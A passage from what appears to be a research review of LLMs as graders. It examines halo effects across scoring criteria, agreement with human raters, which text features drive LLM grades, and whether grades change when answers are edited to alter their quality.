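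In one setting, most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, averaged over the four judges. Conciseness was the most distinct criterion, but it had little effect on the judges' verdicts. The models being compared ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4, and a careful human judge would also have found the worst of them worse at nearly everything. Without human scores for the same criteria, it is unclear how much of the correlation comes from the judges.

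Arena-Hard Auto converts the verdicts into Elo scores, which are chess-style ratings that place every model on one scale. After this conversion, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variance in the rankings. Feuer and colleagues argue that the conversion hides how inconsistent the individual judgments are. However, averaging over 500 questions also legitimately reduces random error. Because each model has only one Elo score, the regression presumably had about a dozen data points for five criteria, and a close fit is easy to get with so few.

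The overall ranking may still predict which models people prefer, and Arena-Hard Auto's developers report a strong correlation with human rankings. But if the criterion scores are nearly interchangeable, they are poor evidence that, for example, one model is more correct and another has better style. A developer who used them to choose what to improve could easily work on the wrong thing.

### Agreement on overall and separate scores

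If people have also scored each criterion, researchers can compare a model's scores with theirs on each one. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) makes this comparison for three versions of Llama 3.1 and two of GPT-OSS. Llama 3.1 70B was the best model throughout. Its agreement with human scores, measured by quadratically weighted kappa (QWK), was 0.60 on ASAP 2.0, a collection of American school essays with one overall score each. On two collections of essays by learners of English, its QWK was lower, at 0.32 on ELLIPSE, which has six criteria, and 0.41 on DREsS, which has three.

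Much of this difference comes from severity rather than from LLMs being better at overall judgments. Llama scored grammar in ELLIPSE about one point too low on a five-point scale, which reduces QWK even if it ranks the essays correctly. The published averages and spreads make it possible to estimate what QWK would be if the average scores were correct.

| Scores | Published QWK | Estimated QWK without the severity difference |
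|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0, overall | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| ELLIPSE, average of six criteria | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| ELLIPSE, cohesion | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| ELLIPSE, grammar | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| DREsS, average of three criteria | 0.41 | 0.46 |

Overall scores still have an advantage, but it is smaller and may come from differences between the essays, because Kucia and colleagues had no essays with both kinds of score. Zhao and colleagues cite the result as a sign that LLMs don't evaluate each criterion independently, but it can't establish that, because an LLM could separate the criteria sharply and still disagree with people about each one.

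The correlation between human and LLM scores on separate criteria can also be close to zero. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) found generally low and non-significant correlations for each criterion of university students' essays. The one exception was Claude 3.5's score for originality, which had a correlation of 0.27 with human scores.

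### Do people separate the criteria?

Human raters show halo too, so correlated scores across criteria don't by themselves show that an LLM grades worse than a person. Sunkavalli found that whether LLMs or humans show more halo can depend on how they are compared.

Raw correlations also tend to make a consistent grader look worse at separating criteria. Suppose the true correlation between two criteria is 0.90. If a human's scores for each have a reliability of 0.60 and the errors are independent, the observed correlation will be 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54. For an LLM with a reliability of 0.95, it will be 0.86. Neither grader has a halo effect, but the LLM's scores correlate much more strongly because they contain less random error.

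Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, come closest to testing, on the same essays, both whether LLM scores match experts' scores and whether LLMs score the criteria separately. They used 140 English essays, nearly all by learners in Asia. Eighty trained raters had scored every essay overall and on ten criteria, including complexity, logicality and willingness to communicate. The full group agreed poorly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.30 for the overall score.

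Bannò and colleagues kept the 12 raters whose scores fitted a Rasch model acceptably on every criterion, which raised alpha to 0.58. They used the Rasch model to combine these raters' scores into a reference that corrects for rater severity. GPT-4.1, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B scored each criterion in a separate request. For each request, Bannò and colleagues averaged all possible scores, weighted by the probability the LLM gave to each, instead of using only the most likely score.

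The table shows rank correlations with the reference for three criteria. "Own score" is the grader's score for that criterion, and "overall score" is the grader's single score for the whole essay, used in place of a criterion score. The human rater is one of the 12, drawn at random for each essay.

| Grader and score | Complexity | Logicality | Willingness to communicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference, overall score | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
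| One human rater, own score | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| One human rater, overall score | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1, own score | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4.1, overall score | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Qwen 2.5, own score | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5, overall score | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1, own score | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1, overall score | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

GPT-4.1's overall scores for essays predicted the experts' logicality scores better than GPT-4.1's own logicality scores did. A school that chose a grader by how closely its scores matched the experts' on each criterion would pick the one that gives only an overall score, which can't show whether an essay's logic is better or worse than its language.

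The first row shows that the human scores differed little from one criterion to another once Bannò and colleagues had combined the 12 raters' scores. This may partly reflect the essays, since learners who write complex English usually write logical English too. It may also reflect a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences the score for each criterion. The raters gave the overall score first, which probably encouraged this. Combining their scores removes individual errors but not an overall impression that they share.

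Bannò and colleagues therefore compared the scores within each essay. They standardised the scores for every criterion and calculated how far each one was from the average of that essay's ten standardised scores. A criterion counted as a relative weakness if its score was below this average by at least one standard deviation of these differences across all essays, and as a relative strength if it was above the average by at least that much. In the invented table, the teacher's evidence score for Essay 1 is a clear weakness, at 1.43 below the average of her three standardised scores, while the LLM's is only 0.17 below its average.

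The researchers then measured how well each grader found the weaknesses and strengths in the human reference. They used F<sub>0.5</sub>, which combines the share of flagged cases that are right with the share of real cases that the grader finds, and gives more weight to the first. A grader that flagged every essay would score about 12 out of 100.

| Grader | Weaknesses, average of ten criteria | Strengths, average of ten criteria |
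|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 33.7 | 32.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 28.3 | 31.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.9 | 35.6 |
| One human rater | 31.4 | 34.6 |

All three LLMs picked up some real differences between criteria. They did about as well as one trained rater, but worse than an average of two human raters. On average, only GPT-4.1 beat the single rater at finding weaknesses, by 2.4 points, and Llama slightly beat the rater at finding strengths. Bannò and colleagues nevertheless conclude that LLMs tend to beat single raters at finding weaknesses and that people are better at finding strengths.

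A model's correlation on a criterion did not predict these results well. GPT-4.1 and Llama had almost the same correlation for logicality (0.81 and 0.82), but GPT-4.1 scored 45 for finding weak logic and 21 for finding strong logic, while Llama scored 28 and 41.

The differences are uncertain because there were only 140 essays, and few of them showed a clear weakness or strength on any given criterion. The human rater also had an advantage, since the reference included each rater's own scores. For every grader, Bannò and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the best result on these same essays, so even random scores would probably have done somewhat better than 12. The weakest results, such as Qwen's 12.7 for low willingness to communicate, are therefore not evidence of skill.

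### When the skills really are independent

An experiment can remove the doubt about the essays by controlling which skills occur together. In *Framing, Judging, Steering*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) simulated students working with an AI system. "Framing" means specifying the task, "judging" means finding flaws in the AI's output, and "steering" means telling the AI how to fix them. GPT-4o-mini wrote the framing and steering responses for 80 simulated students, with each skill independently set to strong or weak. GPT-4o then graded the responses.

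Making framing strong raised the framing grade by 0.62 on a three-point scale and changed the steering grade by only −0.12. Making steering strong raised its own grade by 0.43 and changed the framing grade by −0.07. Three LLMs, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, also passed Campbell and Fiske's test on 40 of the students. The average correlations were:

- same skill, different LLMs: 0.49
- different skills, same LLM: 0.08
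- different skills, different LLMs: 0.06

Apartsin and Aperstein also looked at the 20 students whose skills were either all strong or all weak. The average correlation between their grades on different skills was 0.41, so the grades did move together when the underlying skills did. LLM graders can therefore score criteria separately.

This task was easier than separating argument from language in an essay because each skill had its own response and scoring prompt, and the judging grade depended on which planted flaws the simulated student selected. No people wrote or graded the work, so the 0.49 could also partly reflect errors that the three LLMs share.

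Low correlations in ordinary data are harder to interpret. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) averaged five LLM judges' scores on each of six criteria and found that correlations between the criteria ranged from −0.16 to 0.21 across 86 observations. The researchers take this as a sign that the criteria are distinct, but scores that were mostly random noise would also be nearly uncorrelated. Their interpretation therefore requires evidence that each criterion's scores are reliable.

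Separate prompts don't always help either. They reduced halo in most of the models Sunkavalli tested. In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), which used nine criteria for graduate students' English, separate prompts tended to improve agreement with human graders, but only slightly. RAND found that splitting a rubric into criteria consistently gave less accurate scores than simpler methods. Feuer and colleagues found that asking about one criterion at a time changed the scores a lot but left the ranking of the models largely the same. Separate requests can stop an LLM from copying one score to the next, but each request still includes the whole text.

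### Are the same cases hard to judge?

Two groups of graders can also agree about quality in general but have trouble with different cases. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, using 1,600 computer-written summaries of news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers had scored each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Seventeen fairly small open models, with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, scored the same summaries.

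Cong and colleagues fitted one Rasch model to the human scores and another to the LLM scores. For each summary and criterion, they averaged the absolute differences between the actual scores and the model's expected scores. They call this average "residual hardness". If the expected score is 4 for each of three raters and they give 5, 4 and 2, the residual hardness is (1 + 0 + 2) / 3 = 1.

| Comparison | Rank correlation for quality | Rank correlation for hardness |
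|---|---|---|
| All human raters with all 17 LLMs | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Three experts with the seven largest LLMs | 0.69 | 0.09 |

Restricting the comparison to experts and larger models greatly improved the match on quality but did not improve the match on hardness. Cong and colleagues called a case hard if it was above the median for its group of graders. More cases were hard for the LLMs than for people on consistency (75% versus 51%), but fewer were on coherence (35% versus 57%).

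Cong and colleagues acknowledge that hardness can include structure their model doesn't capture, as well as difficulty. The Rasch model gives each summary a single quality value for all four criteria. If a fluent summary misstates the article, three raters might all give it a 1 for consistency when the model's expected score is 4. The hardness would then be 3, even though the raters agree and may have found the case easy. So the LLMs' high hardness figure for consistency could be partly because they scored it separately from the other criteria.

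Noise may also partly explain the low correlations, because an average of three experts' residuals is a rough measure. Noise is less likely to explain the gap in consistency, which was still 26 percentage points between experts and larger models. Checking a summary against its source may simply be harder for small LLMs than for people.

Cong and colleagues also tried to predict which cases would be easy for people and hard for LLMs, so that a person could review them. They used features such as the article's length, the number of digits and how much the summary compressed the text. Given one such case and one other, their method would pick out the right one 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For relevance alone, the figure was 72%.

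## Which features of an answer drive an LLM's grade?

LLM graders' scores often follow the language of an answer more closely than human scores do. Some studies also suggest that LLMs penalize small mistakes in good essays more than people do, and grade short, thin essays more leniently. Most of this evidence is correlational, so it can't establish which features caused the grades. The explanations LLMs give for their grades don't reliably identify those features either.

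### Recovering a grader's weights

To estimate how much a grader relies on particular features, researchers measure those features in a set of answers and fit a regression to the grader's scores:

score = constant + b<sub>1</sub> × length + b<sub>2</sub> × vocabulary + b<sub>3</sub> × mistakes + remainder

Each coefficient, b, is the difference in score associated with one more unit of that feature, holding the other measured features constant. The researchers then fit the same regression to human scores for the same answers and compare the coefficients.

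The comparison is difficult when features are correlated, as DeepSeek's separate scores were in the computer science study. Suppose two features together explain half the variance in the scores of 100 essays (R² = 0.5), with all variables standardised. The 95% margin of error for each coefficient is about 1.96 × √((1 − R²) / (100 − 3)) × √VIF, where VIF is the variance inflation factor.

| Correlation between the two features | VIF | Margin of error |
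|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | ±0.14 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | ±0.20 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | ±0.45 |

In the last row, a feature with a true coefficient of 0.3 could easily get an estimate anywhere from −0.15 to 0.75. Two graders with the same true coefficients could therefore appear to disagree about whether the feature raises or lowers the grade.

More essays reduce this problem, but they don't help if the regression leaves out a feature that matters. An LLM might judge only the quality of the argument, which nobody has measured. If length and vocabulary each correlate 0.6 with argument quality and 0.5 with each other, a regression of the grade on length and vocabulary would give both a coefficient of (0.6 − 0.5 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.4, with an R² of 0.48. The LLM would seem to base about half its grade on length and vocabulary, although it ignores both.

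*Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) describes earlier analyses of neural essay scorers as observational, including a 2026 study by Manru Wang and colleagues of how LLM scorers weight textual features. To find out whether a feature affects the grade, researchers have to change it and have the LLM grade the answer again.

### Language features in psychology assignments

Corsi and colleagues ran a regression on the 608 psychology assignments they had used to test GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They measured 33 features, including variety of vocabulary, readability and writing errors. Many of these overlapped, so the team used principal component analysis to reduce them to six components that kept 80% of the features' variance. The components are uncorrelated, which makes their coefficients more stable, but each component mixes several features. One combines length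 with density of information, for example, so its coefficient can't show which of the two matters.

The components and the university together explained 11% of the variance in the human marks and 32% to 37% in each LLM's marks. Human and LLM marks both rose with length and rich vocabulary, but only the LLMs' marks clearly rose with sentence complexity. Corsi and colleagues conclude that the LLMs gave more weight to features people already use and added sentence complexity as a new one.

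Random error in the human marks could explain much of the gap in R², because it lowers R² in proportion to reliability. The LLMs gave nearly the same marks each time, so their R² was hardly affected. If people relied on these features exactly as much as the LLMs did, and their marks had a reliability of 0.47 (the lowest of the older figures for compulsory psychology courses), the human R² would be 15% to 17%. It would fall to 11% only if the reliability were between 0.30 and 0.35. So the LLMs probably did depend more on measurable language, but perhaps not three times as much.

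The finding on sentence complexity is also less certain than it looks. The coefficient was 0.34 for the LLMs' combined marks and 0.01 for the human marks, but the 95% interval for the human figure runs from about −0.32 to 0.34. People may reward complex sentences too, by an amount this study was too small to detect. The tendency for features to correlate more strongly with the LLMs' combined marks than with the human marks also varied by university. It held for 29 of the 33 features at Manchester Metropolitan but only 14 at Nottingham.

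In *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), automated scorers of French essays followed linguistic features about as closely as human raters did. For both, the average correlation with these features differed from that of the reference scores by only about 0.01. The automated scorers had probably learned from human-scored essays, whereas the LLMs that Corsi and colleagues tested received only a prompt.

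### Short essays and small mistakes

Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, looked at the essays on which LLMs and people disagreed most. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini, Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 4 Scout, without training any of them for the task. The 5,269 essays came from two ASAP tasks for American school students and from DREsS, which contains essays by university students learning English. Each LLM received an essay with its question and rubric, and returned a score with a short explanation.

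The LLMs agreed only weakly with human raters. On both ASAP tasks, the two human raters had a quadratically weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.72 with each other, while no LLM exceeded 0.30 with either of them. The best LLM on DREsS, Llama 4, reached 0.34. Correlations were higher, at up to 0.57 on the first ASAP task, so part of the disagreement came from how severely the LLMs graded or how they used the scale. Newer models did not consistently do better than older ones from the same company.

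The LLMs tended to score weak essays higher than people did and strong essays lower. Any two imperfect graders would show some of this pattern, as in Sunkavalli's data, so Mathew and colleagues also read the essays with the largest disagreements. Many essays with low human scores were readable but short and underdeveloped. The LLMs often gave them some credit for addressing the question even when the argument was weak.

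Essays with higher human scores were much longer but about as readable, so the LLMs may have given too little weight to length, or to the fuller argument that length allows. This contrasts with the common worry that LLMs reward long-windedness, although an LLM could undervalue fuller arguments in very short essays and still reward padding in long ones.

LanguageTool, an automatic checker, found at least one mistake, most often in spelling, in every essay that human raters had given the highest possible score. The LLMs often scored these essays lower and pointed out the mistakes. Mathew and colleagues suggest that human raters overlook minor errors when the content is good, while LLMs apply the rubric more literally.

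A grader who disagrees with the highest possible score can only go lower, so some of these lower scores were to be expected. Every top essay contained a flagged mistake, so there were no error-free ones for comparison. It would help to compare top essays that have many mistakes with those that have few. Mathew and colleagues acknowledge that the existing datasets can't test their explanation of why people are more tolerant.

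A conference paper from April 2026, *Divergent Preferences Between Human Raters and Large Language Models*, found a similar difference with another model and other students. It estimated the weights that Qwen and human raters gave to 16 features of 505 English essays by Chinese high school students. Their overall scores were highly consistent, but Qwen gave more weight to grammar, vocabulary and sentence complexity, especially in high-scoring essays. The human raters emphasised content and visual presentation more and tolerated minor errors. In Qwen's scoring, sophisticated vocabulary could make up for mistakes in grammar and spelling.

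### Do LLMs' explanations reveal their criteria?

An LLM can also comment on an essay's strengths and weaknesses. Mathew and colleagues used a separate language model to classify each mention of a criterion in these comments as praise or criticism. Essays with high LLM scores received more praise and less criticism, most clearly on DREsS. On the first ASAP task, the pattern was clear for content and organisation but irregular for word choice and sentence fluency.

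They then trained another model to predict each LLM's scores from the number of positive and negative mentions, and used SHAP to estimate how much each count contributed to each prediction. The table shows the three most influential counts for the second ASAP task, with their average influence in brackets. "Conventions" includes grammar and spelling.

| LLM | Most influential | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
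| GPT-3.5 | Criticism of conventions (0.29) | Criticism of style (0.27) | Criticism of organisation (0.23) |
| GPT-4.1 | Praise of ideas (0.61) | Praise of organisation (0.26) | Criticism of organisation (0.22) |
| GPT-5 mini | Criticism of style (0.32) | Praise of ideas (0.31) | Criticism of organisation (0.22) |

GPT-4.1's scores were much more closely related to its comments on ideas than to its comments on grammar, which doesn't fit the simple view that LLMs grade mostly on language. But the comments are GPT-4.1's own and came from the same output as the scores, so they may not show what determined the scores. An LLM that gave an essay a low score because it was short could still criticise its organisation to match.

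In *Unveiling Scoring Processes*, Wu, Saraf and colleagues (2024) had LLMs write out the rubrics they used to score students' answers to science tasks, then compared these with human rubrics. The two sets differed notably. The LLMs often took shortcuts and skipped the logical reasoning that people expected of the students. According to the University of Georgia's *AI may speed up the grading process for teachers* (2025), they did this especially when they saw graded examples without explanations of the grades. The study first appeared in July 2024 and was published in a journal in 2025, so its models are now old.

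A rubric that an LLM writes on request may not describe how it scores. The effect of giving it a human rubric is better evidence, because the researchers changed the instructions and saw the scores change. Accuracy rose from 33.5% without the human rubric to just over 50% with it. With three possible scores, random guessing would be right about 33% of the time, so the LLM may have started close to chance.

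Later studies have not consistently found the same benefit. Corsi and colleagues found that no model benefited from the full university rubric, and the best prompts for Claude and Gemini contained no rubric. Rubrics for science questions may help more because they can list the ideas that a correct answer must contain. *AutoSCORE*, a later paper by Wang, Ding and colleagues that shares three authors with the 2024 study, still lists rubric misalignment among the problems of grading with a single LLM. It proposes a system of several LLMs that identifies the components of an answer as part of scoring it.

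*Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) tested whether LLMs and people give similar reasons when they give the same score. A certified rater and seven older LLMs, from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o1, explained their scores for 30 emails by American college students learning Chinese. Hua and colleagues converted each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical lists and near 0 for unrelated ones.

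| LLM | Average similarity, same score as the rater | Average similarity, one point apart |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

The models' reasons were no more like the rater's when their scores matched. GPT-4o agreed best with this rater's scores (QWK 0.86), but when their scores were one point apart, its explanations had an average similarity of only 0.46 to the rater's. The explanations from o1 were much more similar to the rater's, but its QWK was lower, at 0.66.

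This kind of similarity depends heavily on topic and wording, and explanations that discuss the same criteria can look alike even if one is favourable and the other isn't. Hua and colleagues made this worse when they cleaned the text by removing a standard list of common function words. The list includes "not", so "not clear" and "clear" became the same. They also had explanations from only one human rater, so they could not tell how similar two people's reasons would have been. The results suggest that shared scores need not reflect shared reasons, but they are too crude to show which reasons differed.

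### AI judges of children's writing

No More Marking, a company that sells an assessment service, gives the most favourable account of what AI graders reward. Its judges choose the better of two pieces of writing, and it now uses AI judges alongside human ones. In *The black box of AI assessment* (2026), its director of education, Daisy Christodoulou, and its chief executive, Chris Wheadon, argue that the AI judges largely reward the same things as human judges do.

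They report that two people agree on which piece of creative writing is better about 85% of the time, and that AI judges agree with people 82% to 83% of the time. The AI judges also agree with each other more than people do. If they weighed criteria as people do and were only more consistent, they should agree with a human judge more often than a second human does. They agree slightly less often, which suggests that they weigh some criteria differently, unless the two figures come from different sets of comparisons.

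The AI may not always be at fault when it disagrees with human judges. Christodoulou and Wheadon write that most of the large disagreements come from people pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting. This is Christodoulou's impression from reading the essays after each assessment. A stronger test would have independent readers judge the disputed pairs from typed copies, without knowing which choice was the AI's.

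The company also found that AI scores rise with age as earlier research would predict, quickly at first and then more slowly. When AI judged some schools and humans judged others, the correlations between pupils' results in successive sessions were similar for both groups. These correlations come closer to predictive validity in the strict sense than agreement on the same essay does. But children write more as they get older, and a child who writes a lot in one session will probably do so in the next, so a judge that only counted words might pass both tests. Christodoulou and Wheadon themselves mention essay length as something an AI could measure reliably without measuring writing quality.

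### How often do studies test the construct?

Few studies examine what LLM scores measure. *Conditional validity in LLM-mediated L2 assessment* (Alghamdi and Alghizzi, 2026) reviewed 52 studies from 2022 to 2025 that used LLMs to assess second-language learners or give them feedback. Forty-two compared LLM scores with human scores, but only 11 directly examined whether the LLM's evaluations reflected the language abilities they were meant to assess.

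Several studies in the review found that LLMs gave scores similar to experts' but emphasised different features of the text. Agreement with human scores on individual criteria varied widely. One study found a rank correlation of 0.79 for linguistic accuracy, while another found Pearson correlations of 0.36 for language and 0.18 for organisation. These correlations don't show whether an LLM that agrees with people about organisation is responding to the order of the ideas or to the number of linking phrases.

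Alghamdi and Alghizzi calculated average correlations between LLM and human scores for grammar (11 studies) and for the organisation of a text (9 studies), which could have helped show whether LLMs generally match people better on grammar. They withdrew both averages after an audit because they couldn't find enough compatible, verifiable results to reproduce them. They also withdrew an overall correlation of 0.74, based on 21 studies, and replaced it with 0.66 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.75), based on only three studies.

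Poor reporting makes it harder to explain why results differ. Of the 52 studies, 31 omitted the prompt or gave only part of it, and 14 did not identify the model version. If two of these studies find that grammar affects an LLM's grades by different amounts, the cause could be differences in the students' writing, the prompts or the model versions.

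## Does the grade follow changes in the quality being graded?

LLM graders often give the same verdict after an edit that changes the quality they should be grading. In an experiment with seven small LLMs, the verdict changed after only 32% of the edits that made a scientific claim overreach its evidence. A scoring system built for one test did better with a much cruder change, giving far lower scores to answers that belonged to a different question.

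### Why edit an answer?

Researchers can edit an essay and compare the scores of the two versions, whereas a regression compares different essays. If they add only the missing sources to the essay about the main street, its argument and language can't explain a change in the score. Random variation could, but they can measure it by grading each version several times. Researchers can also change the activations inside a model, but edits work with any grader that returns a score.

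The conclusion depends on whether the edit changes only the quality being tested. Adding sources also makes the essay longer, so a higher score could be a reward for length. A second edit that adds as many words but no evidence would help separate the two explanations.

*Beyond Agreement* (Wang, Hu and Zhao, 2024) compared how two kinds of essay grader respond to edits. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and DeBERTa, two older and much smaller language models, on 9,900 essays from the TOEFL English test. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B only a prompt. They then edited 1,100 other essays, either misspelling 30% of the words in half the sentences or shuffling all the sentences. The table shows the average change in score on a scale from 1 to 5.

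| Grader | QWK with human scores | Change after misspelling | Change after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.74 | −0.92 | −0.01 |
| DeBERTa | 0.74 | −0.92 | −0.06 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.41 | −0.76 | −0.42 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.38 | −0.80 | −0.29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.39 | −0.56 | −0.19 |

The fine-tuned models matched the human scores much better, but they gave an essay almost the same score when its sentences were shuffled. Students rarely write essays like that, so this weakness would hardly affect the match with human scores. No human scored the shuffled essays, so it is unclear how far the scores should have fallen. The gap between the two kinds of grader was also smaller on a second collection of essays.

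### Invariance and sensitivity

Chen and colleagues turn this idea into two measurements. Write J(x) for the grader's verdict on an answer x, and T(x) for the answer after an edit:

- Invariance: S = the probability that J(T(x)) = J(x), for edits that leave the construct alone
- Sensitivity: R = the probability that J(T(x)) ≠ J(x), for edits that change the construct

A valid grader would have an S and an R of 1. The construct determines which edits count towards S and which towards R. For example, correcting the spelling changes the quality being graded if the rubric covers language, but not if it covers only argument.

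The LLM that gives every essay a 12 gives the same verdict before and after any edit, so J(T(x)) always equals J(x). Its invariance, S, is therefore 1 and its sensitivity, R, is 0. A grader that changed its verdict after every edit would have S = 0 and R = 1. Both graders are useless despite a perfect score on one measure, and both average 0.5, so Chen and colleagues report the two numbers separately.

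Measuring S requires comparing the grader's new verdict with its own earlier one, not with the correct score. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick score ten American school essays after changes to blank lines, spacing or indentation. Depending on the change, 35% to 53% of the scores matched the expected ones, and the researchers concluded that formatting disturbs LLMs more than paraphrasing does. But only 38% matched for exact copies of the essays, so formatting probably didn't cause most of the mismatches.

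Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) measured both properties in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* before Chen and colleagues, who write that, to their knowledge, nobody had measured the sensitivity of LLM graders. Of the 2,400 edited answers in the 2024 study, 516 had changes that should not affect the score, and the rest contained deliberate faults, such as a wrong fact or a calculation error. The table restates the study's results for GPT-4 Turbo as S and R.

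| Prompt | S | R, long-form writing | R, facts | R, following instructions | R, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain, then score | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| The same with a rubric | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.67 |

With the rubric, GPT-4 Turbo's scores moved less after both kinds of edit. Anyone who tested only for invariance would have called this an improvement. The rubric prompt used a three-point scale, which leaves little room for a small deduction, but a five-point scale helped only slightly. In some cases GPT-4 Turbo mentioned the fault in its explanation but still gave the same score.

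In research on older essay scorers, *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) calls graders with low sensitivity "overstable" and those with low invariance "oversensitive". *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020) found that replacing up to a quarter of an essay with unrelated content did not lower its score.

### Small edits to scientific claims

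Chen and colleagues tested whether LLMs notice when a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Suppose a study supports the sentence "The method may reduce errors in small rivers." They distinguish two ways of overstating it:

- A scope edit makes the claim cover more: "The method may reduce errors in all rivers."
- A strength edit makes the claim more definite: "The method reduces errors in small rivers."

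One LLM wrote the edits, and an LLM from a different family checked that the facts were unchanged. Three people then read each pair, without knowing which sentence was the original, and decided whether either sentence claimed more than the evidence supported. People had to make this decision because an LLM that misses some kind of change would remove that kind from the test. In an earlier version of the experiment, the checking LLM made the decision, and in one check it rejected all 12 strength edits. Its response each time was that the sentence had changed but the change did not matter.

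The three readers labelled 478 pairs, and any two of them agreed on 85% of the pairs on average. Chen and colleagues kept 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the claim and 96 of the 190 not meant to change it. They dropped every edit that only added words, because the readers disagreed too often about whether the claim had changed. Some early padding, such as "as is well known", asserted something new. The remaining surface edits changed the formatting, formality or clause order, so S in this experiment does not cover padding.

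Each LLM graded on a fixed scale, and a cut-off turned the grades into verdicts. A stricter cut-off makes verdicts change less often after any edit, which raises S and lowers R. To compare the LLMs fairly, Chen and colleagues chose a cut-off for each that kept S at 0.90 or higher.

| LLM | S | R, all edits | R, scope | R, strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
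| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

On average, the verdict changed after 32% of the edits that altered the claim and 5.5% of those that didn't. So the LLMs responded to overstatement but missed about two-thirds of it. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, the most sensitive, missed 44%. All seven models are small or inexpensive, and stronger ones might do better.

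The readers may have mislabelled some edits, which would make R too low. If a tenth of the 246 edits had left the claim unchanged, and the LLMs treated those like the surface edits, R for the others would be (0.319 − 0.1 × 0.055) / 0.9, or about 0.35. The cut-off matters more, because an overstatement might lower an LLM's grade by too little to change the verdict. GLM-4.7 Flash gave so few distinct grades that it had only two usable cut-offs.

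Sensitivity was 0.121 higher for scope edits than for strength edits, with a 95% interval from 0.052 to 0.189. All seven LLMs were more sensitive to scope edits, although Llama 4 Scout was by only 0.003. The difference doesn't seem to come from length, since both kinds of edit changed sentence length by similar amounts. The checking LLM showed the same pattern on a larger set of pairs, where it detected 24% of scope edits and 9% of strength edits.

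The two groups overlap, however. The LLMs were most sensitive to replacing a quantifier with a stronger one, such as "some" with "all", and to extending a claim to a neighbouring field (0.445 for both). They were least sensitive to removing a hedge such as "may" (0.210). But deleting the conditions under which researchers had observed an effect, which counts as a strength edit, changed the verdict more often than widening the population did (0.379 against 0.299). Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a different grouping of the edits that they thought of afterwards fits the results about as well. They also write in their abstract that instructions to be accurate affect scope and strength in opposite directions when a model writes, but they did not run that experiment.

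LLM judges have also shown low sensitivity to flaws other than overstated claims. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B check 493 pairs of answers to health questions. One answer in each pair was meant to meet a given criterion and the other to violate it. Qwen's verdict reversed as it should have in only 38% of pairs, though some answers may not have met or violated the criterion as intended, because another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote them. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested whether LLM judges could detect deliberate damage to the work of AI research agents, and the best overall scores were between 46% and 55%.

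### Test sets that reward surface form

LLM graders do well on public test sets even though they miss so many changes in quality. These sets often consist of pairs of answers with a label for the better one. Chen and colleagues checked how many of the labels a program could predict without understanding the answers. They trained three simple predictors, none of which saw the question. One used only length, another used counts of things like punctuation, digits and hedging words, and the third used short sequences of characters. The table gives the results on pairs the predictors had not trained on, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

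| Test set | Where the labels come from | Labels predicted from surface form |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Votes by people | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | The way the developers built each pair | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | The way the developers built each pair | 62.4% |
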